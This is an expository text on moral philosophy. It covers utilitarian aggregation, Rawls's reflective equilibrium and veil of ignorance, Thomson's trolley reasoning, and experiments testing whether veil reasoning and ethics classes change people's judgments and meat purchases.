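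Amartya Sen and John Weymark made an objection that applies even if all of Harsanyi's premises are true. His utilities come from choices between gambles, but utilitarians want to add up well-being. Both measures rank outcomes for a person in the same order, but they may differ in how much better one outcome is than another.

Ann was indifferent between the centre and a 60% chance of the pool. This may be because the centre would give her 60% of the well-being that the pool would, or because it would give her much less and she prefers to play safe. Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of his or her well-being. The centre's utility of 0.6 for Ann corresponds to a well-being of 0.36, and Ben's 0.7 corresponds to 0.49. The total well-being from the centre is 0.85, compared with 1 for the pool. If Ann and Ben count equally, adding up utilities favours the centre, but adding up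 well-being favours the pool.

In this example, a council that followed Harsanyi's formula would give more weight to gains for people who have less. This view is called prioritarianism, and it is a rival to utilitarianism about well-being, so a prioritarian could accept the whole theorem.

Greaves replies that the objection assumes there was already a definite answer to how much better off Ann is with the pool than with the centre. She compares this to asking whether one cubic package is twice as big as another. "Bigger" has a clear meaning for cubes, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. Similarly, Isaac Newton's followers used "mass" for what relativity treats as two quantities. Greaves suggests that "well-being" was indefinite in this way before decision theory, and that Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise by tying it to choices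 under risk.

If she is right, critics can't say that Harsanyi confused his utilities with a separate quantity that everyone already understood. But someone else could make the word precise in another way, and would then describe the council's ranking as prioritarian. Sen thought that people can judge amounts of well-being by introspection. Greaves thinks this isn't enough to give the question a definite answer, and her own conclusion about the word's meaning is tentative.

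### Utilitarianism for general readers

The online textbook utilitarianism.net, by Richard Yetter Chappell, Darius Meissner and William MacAskill, introduces utilitarianism to a general audience. It separates the theory's claims about outcomes, well-being, equality and aggregation, so a reader who disagrees can say which of them she rejects. It gives arguments for the theory and discusses the main objections. The site also publishes guest essays, including Ng's.

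It also lists general ways of answering a counterexample. A utilitarian can argue that the theory doesn't have the unwelcome implication, that the intuition against it is unreliable, that rival theories have problems just as bad, or that the implication is acceptable. A utilitarian can use these replies against almost any counterexample, as we would expect from someone defending a fixed conclusion. But a deontologist could use the same four, and each can be a good reply in a particular case. It would be a sign of rationalisation if a utilitarian moved from one reply to the next as each failed, without becoming less confident.

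The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the *Consequentialism FAQ* (2011) because he had seen many explanations of consequentialism but few essays that tried to convert people to it. He wrote it for intelligent readers without much background in philosophy and asked for comments. One reader wanted a short definition of consequentialism at the start and disliked the question-and-answer format. Another understood the FAQ well enough but raised objections that a clearer text would not have removed.

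This critic thought Alexander had caricatured the case against pushing the man in Footbridge. The critic argued that people can live together only because they trust one another to respect certain boundaries, the most serious being the ban on unprovoked deadly attack. If everyone broke that ban whenever they calculated that doing so was best, nobody could feel safe. Alexander accepted that such boundaries matter but pointed out that this is itself an argument from consequences. He seems to be right, though many people who condemn the push would still condemn it if nobody found out and trust did not suffer.

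The same critic asked how to compare and add up different people's utilities. Alexander admitted that he had passed over the question by saying that economists had some ideas. The critic compared this to a believer saying that theologians have some ideas about how we know God's commands.

They also disagreed about rationalisation. Alexander thought mathematics and experiments could help settle disputes about consequences, whereas disputes about rights have no solution even in principle. The critic answered that clever advocates can produce a calculation for any side, and that people are very good at inventing airtight arguments that are pure rationalisations. Liu and Ditto's experiment supports the critic, since an essay on whether capital punishment is inherently moral changed readers' beliefs about its effects. Still, evidence can correct a false belief about deterrence, however people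 came to hold it, and utilitarians are at least committed to looking at that evidence.

Readers often object that utilitarianism requires people to give up too much of their money and their loyalties. When the critic asked about family, Alexander said that he might save his mother rather than two strangers, but for reasons other than morality. This answer is consistent, but it gives people who think children have moral duties to their parents no reason to change their minds.

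*Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* discusses a case from the philosopher David Sobel that makes this kind of objection more precise. Joe has two healthy kidneys, and Sally will die without one of them. Consequentialism requires Joe to give her a kidney, and critics say that this demands too much of him. Sobel replies that if Joe may keep both, Sally loses her life, which is a greater loss. The critics must therefore be assuming that a loss a moral theory requires of Joe counts for more than one it allows Sally to suffer. Many people believe something like this, but it is close to what consequentialists deny, so the objection is unlikely to persuade them.

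Nintil's *The Ethics of Scott Alexander* collects Alexander's own later doubts. In 2012 he tried out an argument much like Sidgwick's. Singling out one of sixty identical monkeys for worse treatment would be irrational, and you are a human like other humans, so if you want to satisfy your own preferences, it is rational to want to satisfy everyone's. He said this felt like cheating because he didn't believe that rationality can determine what people should want, which is essentially the egoist's answer to Sidgwick.

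Five months later he wrote that he had once expected the single word "utilitarianism" to produce an elegant moral system matching all his intuitions. Instead, he wrote, "I basically have to enter in all my moral intuitions by hand". This suggests that people applying a short, clear principle can still have to rely mostly on their own judgments. It doesn't show that he was rationalising in 2011, since he evidently noticed the problem and said so.

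### Sidgwick's condition of agreement and the views of philosophers

Sidgwick said that he would have been less confident of his axioms if earlier moralists had not largely agreed with them. The best current evidence about philosophers' views is PhilPapers' *Survey Results* (2020), which covers 1,785 philosophers. It gives separate figures for those who accepted or leaned towards a theory, whether or not they also chose others, and those who chose only that theory. The survey included virtue ethics, which holds that good character is more basic than rules or outcomes.

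| | Accept or lean towards | Chose only this theory |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37% | 25% |
| Deontology | 32% | 20% |
| Consequentialism | 31% | 21% |

Fewer than a quarter of the invited philosophers completed the PhilPapers survey, so the exact percentages may be off. But no plausible correction would produce agreement on any of the three theories. Respondents were less evenly split on cases. In Switch, 63% would turn the trolley and 13% would not, while in Footbridge, 56% would not push the man and 22% would. The survey also bears on Sidgwick's step from good to happiness. It found that 77% would not enter the experience machine, which is hard to explain if they think only happiness matters in the end.

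By Sidgwick's standard, consequentialists and deontologists should therefore both be much less certain, unless they have reason to think their colleagues are more likely to be mistaken than they are. However, the survey asked about whole theories, and Sidgwick meant his condition for axioms. A follower of Ross can accept that everyone's good matters equally from the point of view of the universe, and still reject utilitarianism because he thinks there are other duties too. The figures are therefore better evidence against the claim that benevolence is the *only* basic principle than against the axiom itself.

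Derek Parfit, who greatly admired Sidgwick, thought the disagreement was less deep than it looks. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that the best versions of Kantianism, consequentialism and contractualism converge, and he compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. He revised Kant's principle to require that people follow the rules that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. He then argued that everyone could rationally choose the rules whose acceptance would make things go best, because even those who would do better under other rules have strong enough impartial reasons to choose them. Rules with much worse results would fail this test, he thought, because the people who would suffer from them would have good reason to refuse. Kantians should therefore endorse the same rules as a consequentialist who judges rules by their results.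 Parfit argued that T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which acts are wrong if they break rules that nobody could reasonably reject, also leads to these rules.

If this is right, a Kantian and a consequentialist could agree about which acts are wrong and differ only about why. But the consequentialist would first have to stop judging acts by their results, as Sidgwick judged them, because Parfit's convergence is with a theory that judges rules. Those rules might well forbid the push in Footbridge. Kantians have complained that Parfit's revised principle leaves out much of what mattered to Kant. In a commentary that Parfit published in the same work, Susan Wolf questioned why we should expect a single mountain. Parfit's argument also leaves out virtue ethics, the most popular answer in the survey.

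Comparing only the best versions of theories is also difficult because Parfit chose and revised those versions himself, and he badly wanted them to agree. That doesn't refute his arguments for the revisions, but if a Kantian thinks a revision makes the theory worse, Parfit has not yet shown that this Kantian agrees with defenders of the other theories.

Parfit also replied more directly to the problem of disagreement. He predicted that people would come to hold similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. On this view, today's disagreement doesn't matter much, because philosophers don't meet these conditions. Nobody can test the prediction directly, and it would be empty if we treated every remaining disagreement as a sign of distortion. To avoid that, we would need to identify the distorting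 influences without first deciding which moral view is correct.

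## Rawls's method of building a theory from the judgments people already hold

Four decades before Parfit, the American political philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to screen out distorting influences on moral judgment. He set aside any judgment, whatever its content, that people make when they are badly informed, frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He then built a theory of justice from the rest.

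Near the beginning of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls wrote that each person has an inviolability that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override. A utilitarian would want an argument for this, but Rawls offered it as a conviction that a theory of justice should try to account for. Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out in *Reflective Equilibrium* (2022) that everyone begins ethical inquiry with many such convictions.

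Rawls admits this, so part of Nietzsche's charge does not apply to him. He does not disguise a prior conviction as the result of pure logic. But a person can be honest about where she started and still build a theory that only defends the opinions she already held.

### The procedure

Rawls called his goal reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgments agree because she has adjusted them to each other. She can work towards it in four stages:

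1. *Select considered judgments.* She keeps the judgments she made when she knew the facts, was calm and had nothing to gain. They can be about single cases or whole institutions.
2. *Propose principles.* She looks for general principles that would explain these judgments and apply to new cases.
3. *Revise either side.* When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she may change either. Rawls treated the injustice of religious intolerance and racial discrimination as fixed points, but only provisionally.
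4. *Widen the search.* She compares her principles with rival ones and the arguments for them, and checks whether they fit what psychology, economics and other fields have found out about people and societies.

Someone who makes only small changes and stops after the third stage has reached a narrow equilibrium. Rawls wanted a wide equilibrium, though he doubted that anyone could consider every principle and argument.

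The first stage can protect the views a person already holds, because Rawls also wanted to drop judgments that people make with hesitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a man with far-right views who feels some attraction to equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. The filter would remove the judgments that might have corrected him. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, argue against selecting judgments in advance at all. The filter also lets some errors through. The philosophers whose verdicts on Switch depended on reading order were presumably calm, and had nothing to gain from either answer.

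### Thomson's two answers to one conflict

Judith Jarvis Thomson twice faced the same conflict between a principle and a judgment, and resolved it in opposite ways. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), she began with Philippa Foot's principle that killing one person is worse than letting five die. The principle explains why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy young man to save five patients who need organs. It also allows the driver of a runaway trolley to turn it, because a driver who stays on course kills five people rather than letting them die.

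A bystander at a switch, by contrast, lets five people die if he does nothing and kills one if he turns the trolley, so Foot's principle forbids him to turn it. Thomson judged that he may turn it and concluded that the principle is false.

She then needed another explanation of what the surgeon does wrong. Perhaps he uses the young man, since he could not save his patients if the young man vanished, whereas the bystander could still save the five if the side track were empty. Thomson tested this explanation by imagining that the side track loops back towards the five, and that only the body of a large workman on it stops the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs the workman too, but Thomson couldn't believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference, so she thought this explanation was also too simple.

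In 2008 she kept the principle and gave up the judgment. Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, reconstructs how she got there. Thomson could have restored consistency at once by dropping her verdict on the bystander. Rechnitzer argues that this would have been illegitimate, because the verdict seemed compelling and the only thing against it was that it didn't fit. Thomson looked at more cases first:

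1. Suppose the bystander can also turn the trolley onto himself. He must not turn it onto the workman, because that makes someone else pay for a good deed he could pay for himself. He may also let the five die, since morality does not require him to give up his life.
2. Now take away the option of turning it onto himself, and suppose he would not have used it anyway. He can't decently make the workman pay a price that he would refuse to pay.
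3. Suppose instead that he would gladly have died for the five. The workman has no duty to be so generous, and probably isn't, so the bystander still may not choose for him.
4. Every bystander either would or would not have sacrificed himself, so no bystander may turn the trolley.

By the end, the original verdict conflicted with several other judgments about very similar cases, and Rechnitzer thinks Thomson could defend giving it up. But Rechnitzer concludes that Thomson had not reached reflective equilibrium, because she did not compare her position with rival ones or support it with background theories, and she relied on a disputed distinction between killing and letting die. Frances Kamm has also objected to the second step, arguing that a government may sometimes draft a man into the army even if the people drafting him would not volunteer.

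The two papers show that a conflict alone does not determine which side should give way. They also show that the method can lead a philosopher to give up a verdict she had found obvious. Thomson did this even though most people share the verdict, which is not what we would expect from someone who was only defending her first opinion. Rechnitzer adds that a person can accept Thomson's conclusion and still have a strong intuition that the bystander may turn the trolley. Such a person no longer treats the intuition as decisive, even though she can't get rid of it.

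### The original position

Reflective equilibrium doesn't favour any particular theory of justice, so Rawls added a thought experiment, the original position, to choose between theories. *A Theory of Justice* asks readers to imagine that the future members of a society choose its basic principles "in one joint act" behind a veil of ignorance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, they don't know their own characteristics, their ideas of a good life or their society's historical circumstances. They do know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences. Each looks at a list of the main conceptions of justice and picks the one that would best serve her interests. Since she might turn out to be anybody, she can't favour the rich or the talented.

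Rawls thought these people would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the most extensive basic liberties compatible with the same liberties for all. The second allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible and are attached to positions open to everyone under fair conditions. Rawls called the requirement about the least advantaged the difference principle. The first principle has priority, so a society may not restrict poor people's freedom of speech to raise their incomes.

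Rawls put wealth, race and talent behind the veil because he already thought they should not influence the choice of principles, so the original position is not an independent proof of his principles. He wrote that he wanted to define it so as to get the "desired solution". If it had produced principles that conflicted with firm considered judgments, he could have changed its description. The thought experiment can still be useful, because a reader may be more confident that nobody should design laws to suit their own family than she is of any theory about incomes.

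### Two societies of three people

Suppose the people behind the veil have to choose between two societies, each with three members. They know the incomes, in thousands of dollars, but not who will receive them.

| | Incomes | Lowest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| First society | 10, 20, 90 | 10 | 40 |
| Second society | 18, 22, 40 | 18 | 26.7 |

Someone following maximin, the rule of making the worst position as good as possible, would choose the second society, while someone maximising the average would choose the first. Harsanyi had argued that an impartial person should act as if she had an equal chance of being anyone, which leads to maximising average utility rather than average income.

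The difference between utility and income matters because an extra thousand dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The first society still has slightly higher average utility if each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, but the second has the higher average if each doubling adds only half as much as the previous one. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's reasoning could therefore prefer the second society.

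But she would not always agree with Rawls. If the incomes in the first society were 17, 500 and 900, she would almost certainly switch to it, whereas maximin would still require the second. The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether people behind the veil should treat each place as equally likely and weigh possible gains against possible losses. Rawls denied that they have any basis for estimating these probabilities. He also assumed that they would care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum and would find outcomes below it intolerable. An income of 17 is hardly intolerable if 18 is satisfactory, so maximin is least convincing when the lowest incomes in the two societies are close.

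*Cultural theory and political philosophy* traces Rawls's difference principle to pessimism and aversion to risk and ambiguity. This is a debunking argument, since it suggests that the principle appeals mainly to cautious people. The people in the original position can't be acting on their own timidity, because the veil hides their temperaments from them. But Rawls still had to decide how cautious they would be, and a bolder theorist might have made them less so.

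### The objection that the method tidies up inherited opinion

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that being confident of a moral belief does not make it credible. If the beliefs have no initial support, making them consistent may produce only a coherent fiction. Brandt and R. M. Hare suspected that many considered judgments are prejudices. Peter Singer added that some are evolved emotional responses, such as the reaction to the Footbridge case, and that a moral theory should not have to fit them.

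A landowner who is calm, well read and childless might be sure that his servants' children need no schooling. He has nothing obvious to gain, so his view meets Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment. He then adopts the principle that everyone should receive the education suited to their station. His judgment and his principle now agree, but neither is better supported than before.

Norman Daniels, who developed the idea of wide reflective equilibrium, would say the landowner has stopped too early. The landowner also has to ask whether his principle fits background theories, such as a theory of what children can learn. Daniels required that these theories have some support apart from the judgments the principle is meant to explain. If the landowner's only reason for believing that servants' children can't learn algebra is his certainty that they needn't, the belief adds no support to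 his principle. If he teaches some of them and they do as well as his nephews, he has a reason against his principle that didn't come from his moral opinions.

This is a good answer to the claim that the method can only tidy up opinions. It works less well when a prejudice doesn't depend on any claim about facts. The landowner could say that servants' children learn well but still ought to know their place. He would then need a reason why birth should fix a person's place, but Daniels can only insist that he compare it with rival reasons.

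T. M. Scanlon accepts that someone can search for equilibrium conscientiously and still end up with principles that are not justified. When two people reach different results, he asks them to trace where they diverged. They may have started with different judgments, considered different principles or resolved a conflict differently. Each should then ask who made the better decision at that point. If both decisions still look good, Scanlon thinks they may have found two equally justified views.

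Singer also objects that wide equilibrium is "close to vacuous" if it lets people discard any judgment for any good reason, including his own argument about evolution, because it then amounts to telling them to think about everything. Scanlon grants that this is largely correct, but points out that the method does rule out deciding in advance that a class of judgments is justified or that a class of considered judgments should be left out.

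Singer's argument against the Footbridge intuition also starts from a considered judgment. He holds that it makes no moral difference that people could kill by pushing someone a million years ago but could kill with trolleys only recently. This judgment is more general than the verdict on Footbridge, and Singer has to argue for trusting one kind of conviction over the other, as anyone else would.

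### Telling revision from rationalisation

Someone revising her views and someone rationalising them may both end up with judgments and principles that agree, so we have to look at how they got there to tell them apart. One sign is whether someone applies her reasons for discarding a judgment to judgments she likes. A utilitarian might dismiss the verdict on Footbridge because moral intuitions depend on the order people read the cases in. But reading order affected verdicts on Switch more, so she should be even more wary of citing the popular verdict on Switch in her favour. If she isn't, reading order is probably not her real reason.

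Keeping a record also helps. Rechnitzer could check Thomson's revision because Thomson had published each case and principle on the way to her conclusion. People who remember only their final position can easily believe they always had good reasons for it. Writing down beforehand which result would make them give up a principle makes it harder for them to invent an exception later.

Alice Baderin suggests that philosophers also test their principles against the public's verdicts on cases, because philosophers have often already adjusted their own verdicts to fit their theories. A philosopher may reject some of the public's verdicts, but if they never lead her to change her theory, she probably isn't seriously looking for equilibrium.

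Making people compare cases is not enough. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, asked participants to consider Switch and Footbridge at the same time. They tended to reject the principle that it matters whether a death is intended, and to favour acting in both cases or in neither. They became more consistent, but in opposite directions. Some may also have had a sound reason to distinguish the cases and dropped it because treating similar stories differently looked arbitrary. Under similar pressure, the students interviewed about Julie and Mark gave up reasons they still believed.

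### What groups choose when they don't know their place

Rawls's claim about what people would choose behind the veil is partly a prediction, which Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*. They wanted to know whether people would agree unanimously on a principle of justice and whether they would choose the difference principle. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports 98 experiments from this project, with students at two universities in the United States, one in Canada and one in Poland.

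The five members of each group learned about four principles: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum (the floor), or maximise the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest. After passing a test on these, each student made four practice choices between income distributions and drew a slip of paper that assigned them to an income class. The experimenters paid one dollar for every $10,000 of income.

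The group then spent about 25 minutes on average discussing which principle to adopt, and voted in secret. If everyone agreed, the experimenters picked a distribution that fitted the principle and assigned each student a place in it at random. If not, they picked a distribution at random. In some versions, the income differences were larger, or the students began with a $40 credit and chose how to distribute losses. In another, the experimenters left any mention of justice out of the instructions.

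Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. The seven that failed were all in Poland, where the experimenters stopped the discussion after five minutes. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three in four chose to maximise the average income with a floor under the lowest income. Ten chose to maximise the average alone, and one chose to maximise the lowest income. The average floor was between $10,000 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, and close to $20,000 in Poland.

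In the three-person example, a group that set the floor at 9 would choose the first society, and a group that set it at 15 would choose the second. The groups therefore agreed on a type of principle more than on how much to give the poor. Hare had anticipated their choice in 1973, when he pointed out that people insure their houses because a fire could ruin them, but don't try to make the worst outcome as good as possible at any cost.

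The result counts against Rawls's prediction, but less strongly than it first appears. The students knew they would be assigned places at random, so their situation was closer to Harsanyi's lottery than to Rawls's original position, where people don't know the probabilities. They also had only a few dollars at stake, rather than their prospects for a whole life. Frohlich and Oppenheimer acknowledge that the stakes were small and varied them for that reason.

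The experimenters also claim that these choices show something about what is fair, because the students had to reason impartially. But although the students didn't know their future places, they still knew their own opinions. One student said, "I don't want to see people starve to death", but objected to any limit on his or her own income. Another said that welfare is not justice. They had brought these views with them, and the compromise on a floor may owe as much to North American and Polish politics as to the veil.

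Later experiments also found little support for the difference principle. In one by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, described in an abstract reprinted by National Affairs, participants chose more equal distributions behind the veil than in front of it, but only a minority followed maximin. Many wanted more equality than they needed to insure themselves against ending up poor, so that fear alone does not explain the veil's effect.

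In 1995 Rawls accepted that a reasonable liberal theory could replace the difference principle with one that improves social well-being while guaranteeing everyone adequate means. Most of the groups had chosen a similar principle.

### Whether the veil changes later judgments

Frohlich and Oppenheimer studied the choices people make behind a veil of ignorance. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Huang, Greene and Bazerman asked whether reasoning this way changes the moral judgments people make afterwards. Joshua Greene had previously argued that deontology rationalises emotion.

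In the Footbridge experiment, some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people involved. They said whether, for purely selfish reasons, they would want the push, which gave them a five in six chance of living, or no push, which gave them one in six. They then judged the ordinary version, and approved of the push more often than a control group who had judged only that version. The exercise had similar effects on a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars and a real choice between a more and a less effective charity.

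Any exercise about numbers might have this effect, so the researchers varied the odds in an experiment with 735 people. Participants considered a self-driving car that could kill either its one passenger or nine pedestrians. The veil group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger. The others imagined a nine in ten chance, so they also had to think about probabilities and other people's positions, but without being impartial. The veil group was more willing to let the car sacrifice its passenger to save the pedestrians.

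Another possible explanation for this difference is that people who have just said they would want the car to swerve call swerving acceptable to stay consistent, while the reversed odds encourage the opposite answer. Huang and colleagues report that anchoring, in which an earlier answer pulls a later one towards it, does not account for their effects. Even so, the exercise may work partly because people want their moral verdict to match what they would choose impartially in the same case. That desire would not be a bad influence, since Rawls's method also relies on people wanting their judgments to agree.

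During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether the exercise reduces self-interest. Their study, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, described a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and either would live to 80 if saved. Participants judged whether it was acceptable for the doctor to give the ventilator to the younger patient. Some first imagined that they had an equal chance of being either patient, and so of gaining 15 or 55 more years of life.

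The exercise made people more favourable to saving the younger patient in the first study, with 414 participants, and in a replication with 1,276. The effect was largest among older participants. Those who hadn't done the exercise tended to oppose favouring the young, while those who had tended to approve. This suggests that self-interest influenced the older participants' opposition, even though some might sincerely have defended it by saying that first come, first served is fair. Rawls wanted to exclude self-interested judgments, but people can't always tell which of their judgments are self-interested.

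Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that the findings support consequentialism. That conclusion depends on the equal odds. A selfish person with an equal chance of being any of six people will want the option that saves five, so the exercise turns the moral question into one about maximising her own chances. A deontologist can agree that she would want the man pushed under those conditions but deny that this gives anyone the right to push him without his consent. The experiments show that impartial self-interest leads people towards the greater good in these dilemmas, but not that morality consists of impartial self-interest.

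The veil of ignorance can also lead people to favour the worst off over the greatest total. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 people chose a principle for an AI assistant serving a group, either to help the worst-off member or to produce the largest total. People who did not know their own position chose to help the worst off more often than people who did. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them. Someone who had picked a principle only because it suited her would have had a reason to change it.

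## Trials that test whether moral arguments change what people eat and give

The veil-of-ignorance exercise changed people's judgments, but most of those judgments required no sacrifice. It is harder to persuade people to give up money or something they enjoy. If people only use arguments to defend attitudes they already have, they should respond to a new argument against a comfortable habit by finding an excuse and carrying on. Researchers have tested this with meat and charity, because they can measure what people buy and donate as well as what they say.

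### The argument against factory-farmed meat

The best-known trials used "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" (2004), a ten-page article for beginners by the philosopher James Rachels. In outline, the argument is:

1. It is wrong to cause suffering without a good enough reason.
2. Factory farming makes animals suffer a great deal.
3. The pleasure people get from the taste of meat is not a good enough reason for that much suffering.
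4. So factory farming is wrong, and people should not support it by eating the meat it produces.

Someone who would report a neighbour for starving a dog already accepts something like the first premise. Critics more often reject the third, because they think animals count for much less than people. Others accept the first three steps but reject the last, since one customer's sandwich probably makes no difference to how many chickens a farm raises. Utilitarians and deontologists can both accept the argument, so students don't have to adopt a moral framework first.

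The argument starts from a value most students already hold, so Hume could accept that it might change what they eat. The trials test only whether people will apply such a value to their own lunch.

### Classes and receipts at Riverside

Before the study reported in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), Cokelet and Singer expected students who studied the argument to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change because of the earlier survey of ethics professors.

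The trial took place in 2017 in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, with 1,332 students. For one week, about half of the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat, and the others covered the ethics of charity as a control. Students in the meat groups read Rachels's article, could watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms, and discussed the argument for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. About a week later, both groups received an anonymous questionnaire. The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 food purchases made by 495 of the students with their campus cards. The students did not know that anyone would examine these records.

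Assignment was only roughly random. Students could not tell which groups would discuss which topic. In the spring courses, the researchers controlled enrolment to spread students evenly across paired groups, but they could not do this in the autumn. The teaching assistants chose their own topics, and all who taught the meat groups were vegetarians.

After the classes, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The meat groups also bought less meat than before, while the charity groups' meat purchases did not change.

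*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) describes a second trial at the same university, from 2019. This time all 730 students in the analysis studied Rachels's argument, and about half of the groups began by watching the film. The comparison group was 226 students who were not taking the courses. The table gives the share of purchases that contained meat before and after the discussion. The last two columns leave out small purchases, which were mostly snacks and drinks.

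| | All, before | All, after | $4.99 or more, before | $4.99 or more, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, charity | 27.9% | 28.7% | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| 2017, meat | 28.1% | 24.8% | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| 2019, not in the courses | 30.7% | 30.4% | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| 2019, meat without film | 29.8% | 25.1% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| 2019, meat with film | 29.6% | 20.9% | 51.4% | 36.7% |

Hardly any students became vegetarian. In the first trial, the researchers could identify only one who clearly stopped buying meat after the class. Meat purchases fell mainly because many students bought somewhat less, and the drop showed no sign of fading over the several weeks of records. The researchers had hoped to follow the second set of students for longer, but the COVID-19 pandemic closed the campus restaurants.

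One result from 2017 doesn't fit with the others. The researchers also gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant that had just added attractive vegan dishes. In both the meat and charity groups, only 10% of the students who used the voucher bought a vegetarian meal. Two thirds of the vouchers went unused, so the researchers could have missed a small effect, but they had originally planned to rely on this measure.

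The card records have weaknesses too. Only nine teaching assistants led the meat groups in 2017, and the share of students who agreed with Rachels ranged from 27% to 59% depending on the assistant. The main analyses didn't allow for this, so they probably overstate how certain the result is. The 2019 trial had card records for only 113 of the students who took the classes, and the fall in the groups without the film was barely significant. Still, both trials found effects in the same direction, and the researchers registered their main predictions for the second in advance.

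Students' opinions only weakly predicted their purchases. In the 2019 trial, students who called factory-farmed meat unethical bought meat in 20% of their later purchases, compared with 26% for those who did not. If the argument worked mainly by convincing students of its conclusion, we would expect a larger gap. Perhaps some students already agreed with Rachels and only then decided to act on it, while others stayed unconvinced but found meat less appetising.

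### A talk about climate and health

The longest record comes from Occidental College in Los Angeles. In *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023), the economists Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante randomly assigned whole economics classes to one of two talks and followed 213 students through more than 100,000 meals. Some classes heard about economic inequality. The others spent about 25 minutes on how meat production contributes to climate change and 20 on the health benefits of eating less meat. The speaker urged these students to eat less meat and gave them a list of plant-based meals in the college dining halls.

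Compared with the control group, students who heard the talk about meat became 5.6 percentage points less likely to choose a meal with meat. The difference grew from 4.6 points in the first year to 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third, partly because some students left college. Among the 145 who bought meals in all three years, the effect was steadier, at 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points.

Accounts of the first year differ. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to about their old level by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, a summary of the economists' first paper, reports that the effect was weaker after the first semester but still significant over the whole academic year. The economists' estimates adjust for the student, date and hour of each meal, which may explain why they differ from the raw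 percentages. With only ten classes, chance also matters a good deal. The students who heard about meat were already eating less of it than the control group before the talk.

The talk did not mention animal suffering, and a student could have followed its advice only for her own health. So this trial is better evidence that one class can change a habit for years than that a moral argument can. Such successes also seem unusual. In 2025, Seth Ariel Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur combined randomised trials of many ways to reduce meat consumption, including persuasion, and found a very small average effect.

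### Images, facts and social pressure

Even at Riverside, besides the argument itself, students heard facts about farms, some saw upsetting footage, and they sat in a room with people who might approve or disapprove of them.

The footage does not seem to have been necessary. After the 2019 classes, 51% of students in the film groups and 56% in the other groups called factory-farmed meat unethical. When teaching assistants invited students to pledge to avoid such meat for 24 hours, 36% in the film groups and 41% in the others did. Purchases fell further in the film groups, but there were too few students to say whether the film caused the difference. In *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) found that a 20-minute documentary greatly changed what people intended to eat but not what they ate.

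Strong feelings may also depend on moral judgment. Faunalytics' *Can Informative Videos Reduce Meat Consumption?* describes a study in which students reported a lot of sadness and disgust after watching footage of pigs on farms, but only shame was significantly linked to giving up meat afterwards. People feel ashamed when they think they have done something wrong, but they can be disgusted by a slaughterhouse without blaming themselves. This is weak evidence because it is a correlation in students' own reports over two weeks.

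New facts are harder to separate from the argument, because Rachels's second premise is a factual claim. A student who stops buying bacon because she learns how farms keep pigs is responding to a reason, even if she never thinks about the other premises. Ayer expected moral arguments to work this way. But a fact can also put her off for non-moral reasons, for instance if she reads about manure and worries about infection.

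People can resist facts as well. In *Climate Change and Diet*, Bose, Hills and Sgroi (2020) gave 1,220 Americans information about meat and the climate. Participants made the largest cuts to the number of days they planned to eat meat when they received extra scientific information or learned how much difference their own diet could make. Those who ate the most meat resisted the information most and were the most likely to say that it was morally wrong to confront people with the consequences of their behaviour. This looks like rationalisation of a habit, although they may have eaten more meat because they had always doubted such claims.

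Social pressure is the most serious rival explanation. The share of students who took the pledge ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. In one class, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. Students were also more likely to pledge if their teaching assistant had told them about being vegetarian.

Pressure of this kind should matter less when a student buys lunch weeks later. In 2019 most of the teaching assistants ate meat, and their students reduced their meat purchases about as much as the students of vegetarians did, so the students were probably not simply copying their instructors. They could still have influenced one another, or come to think that avoiding meat was more normal than they had thought.

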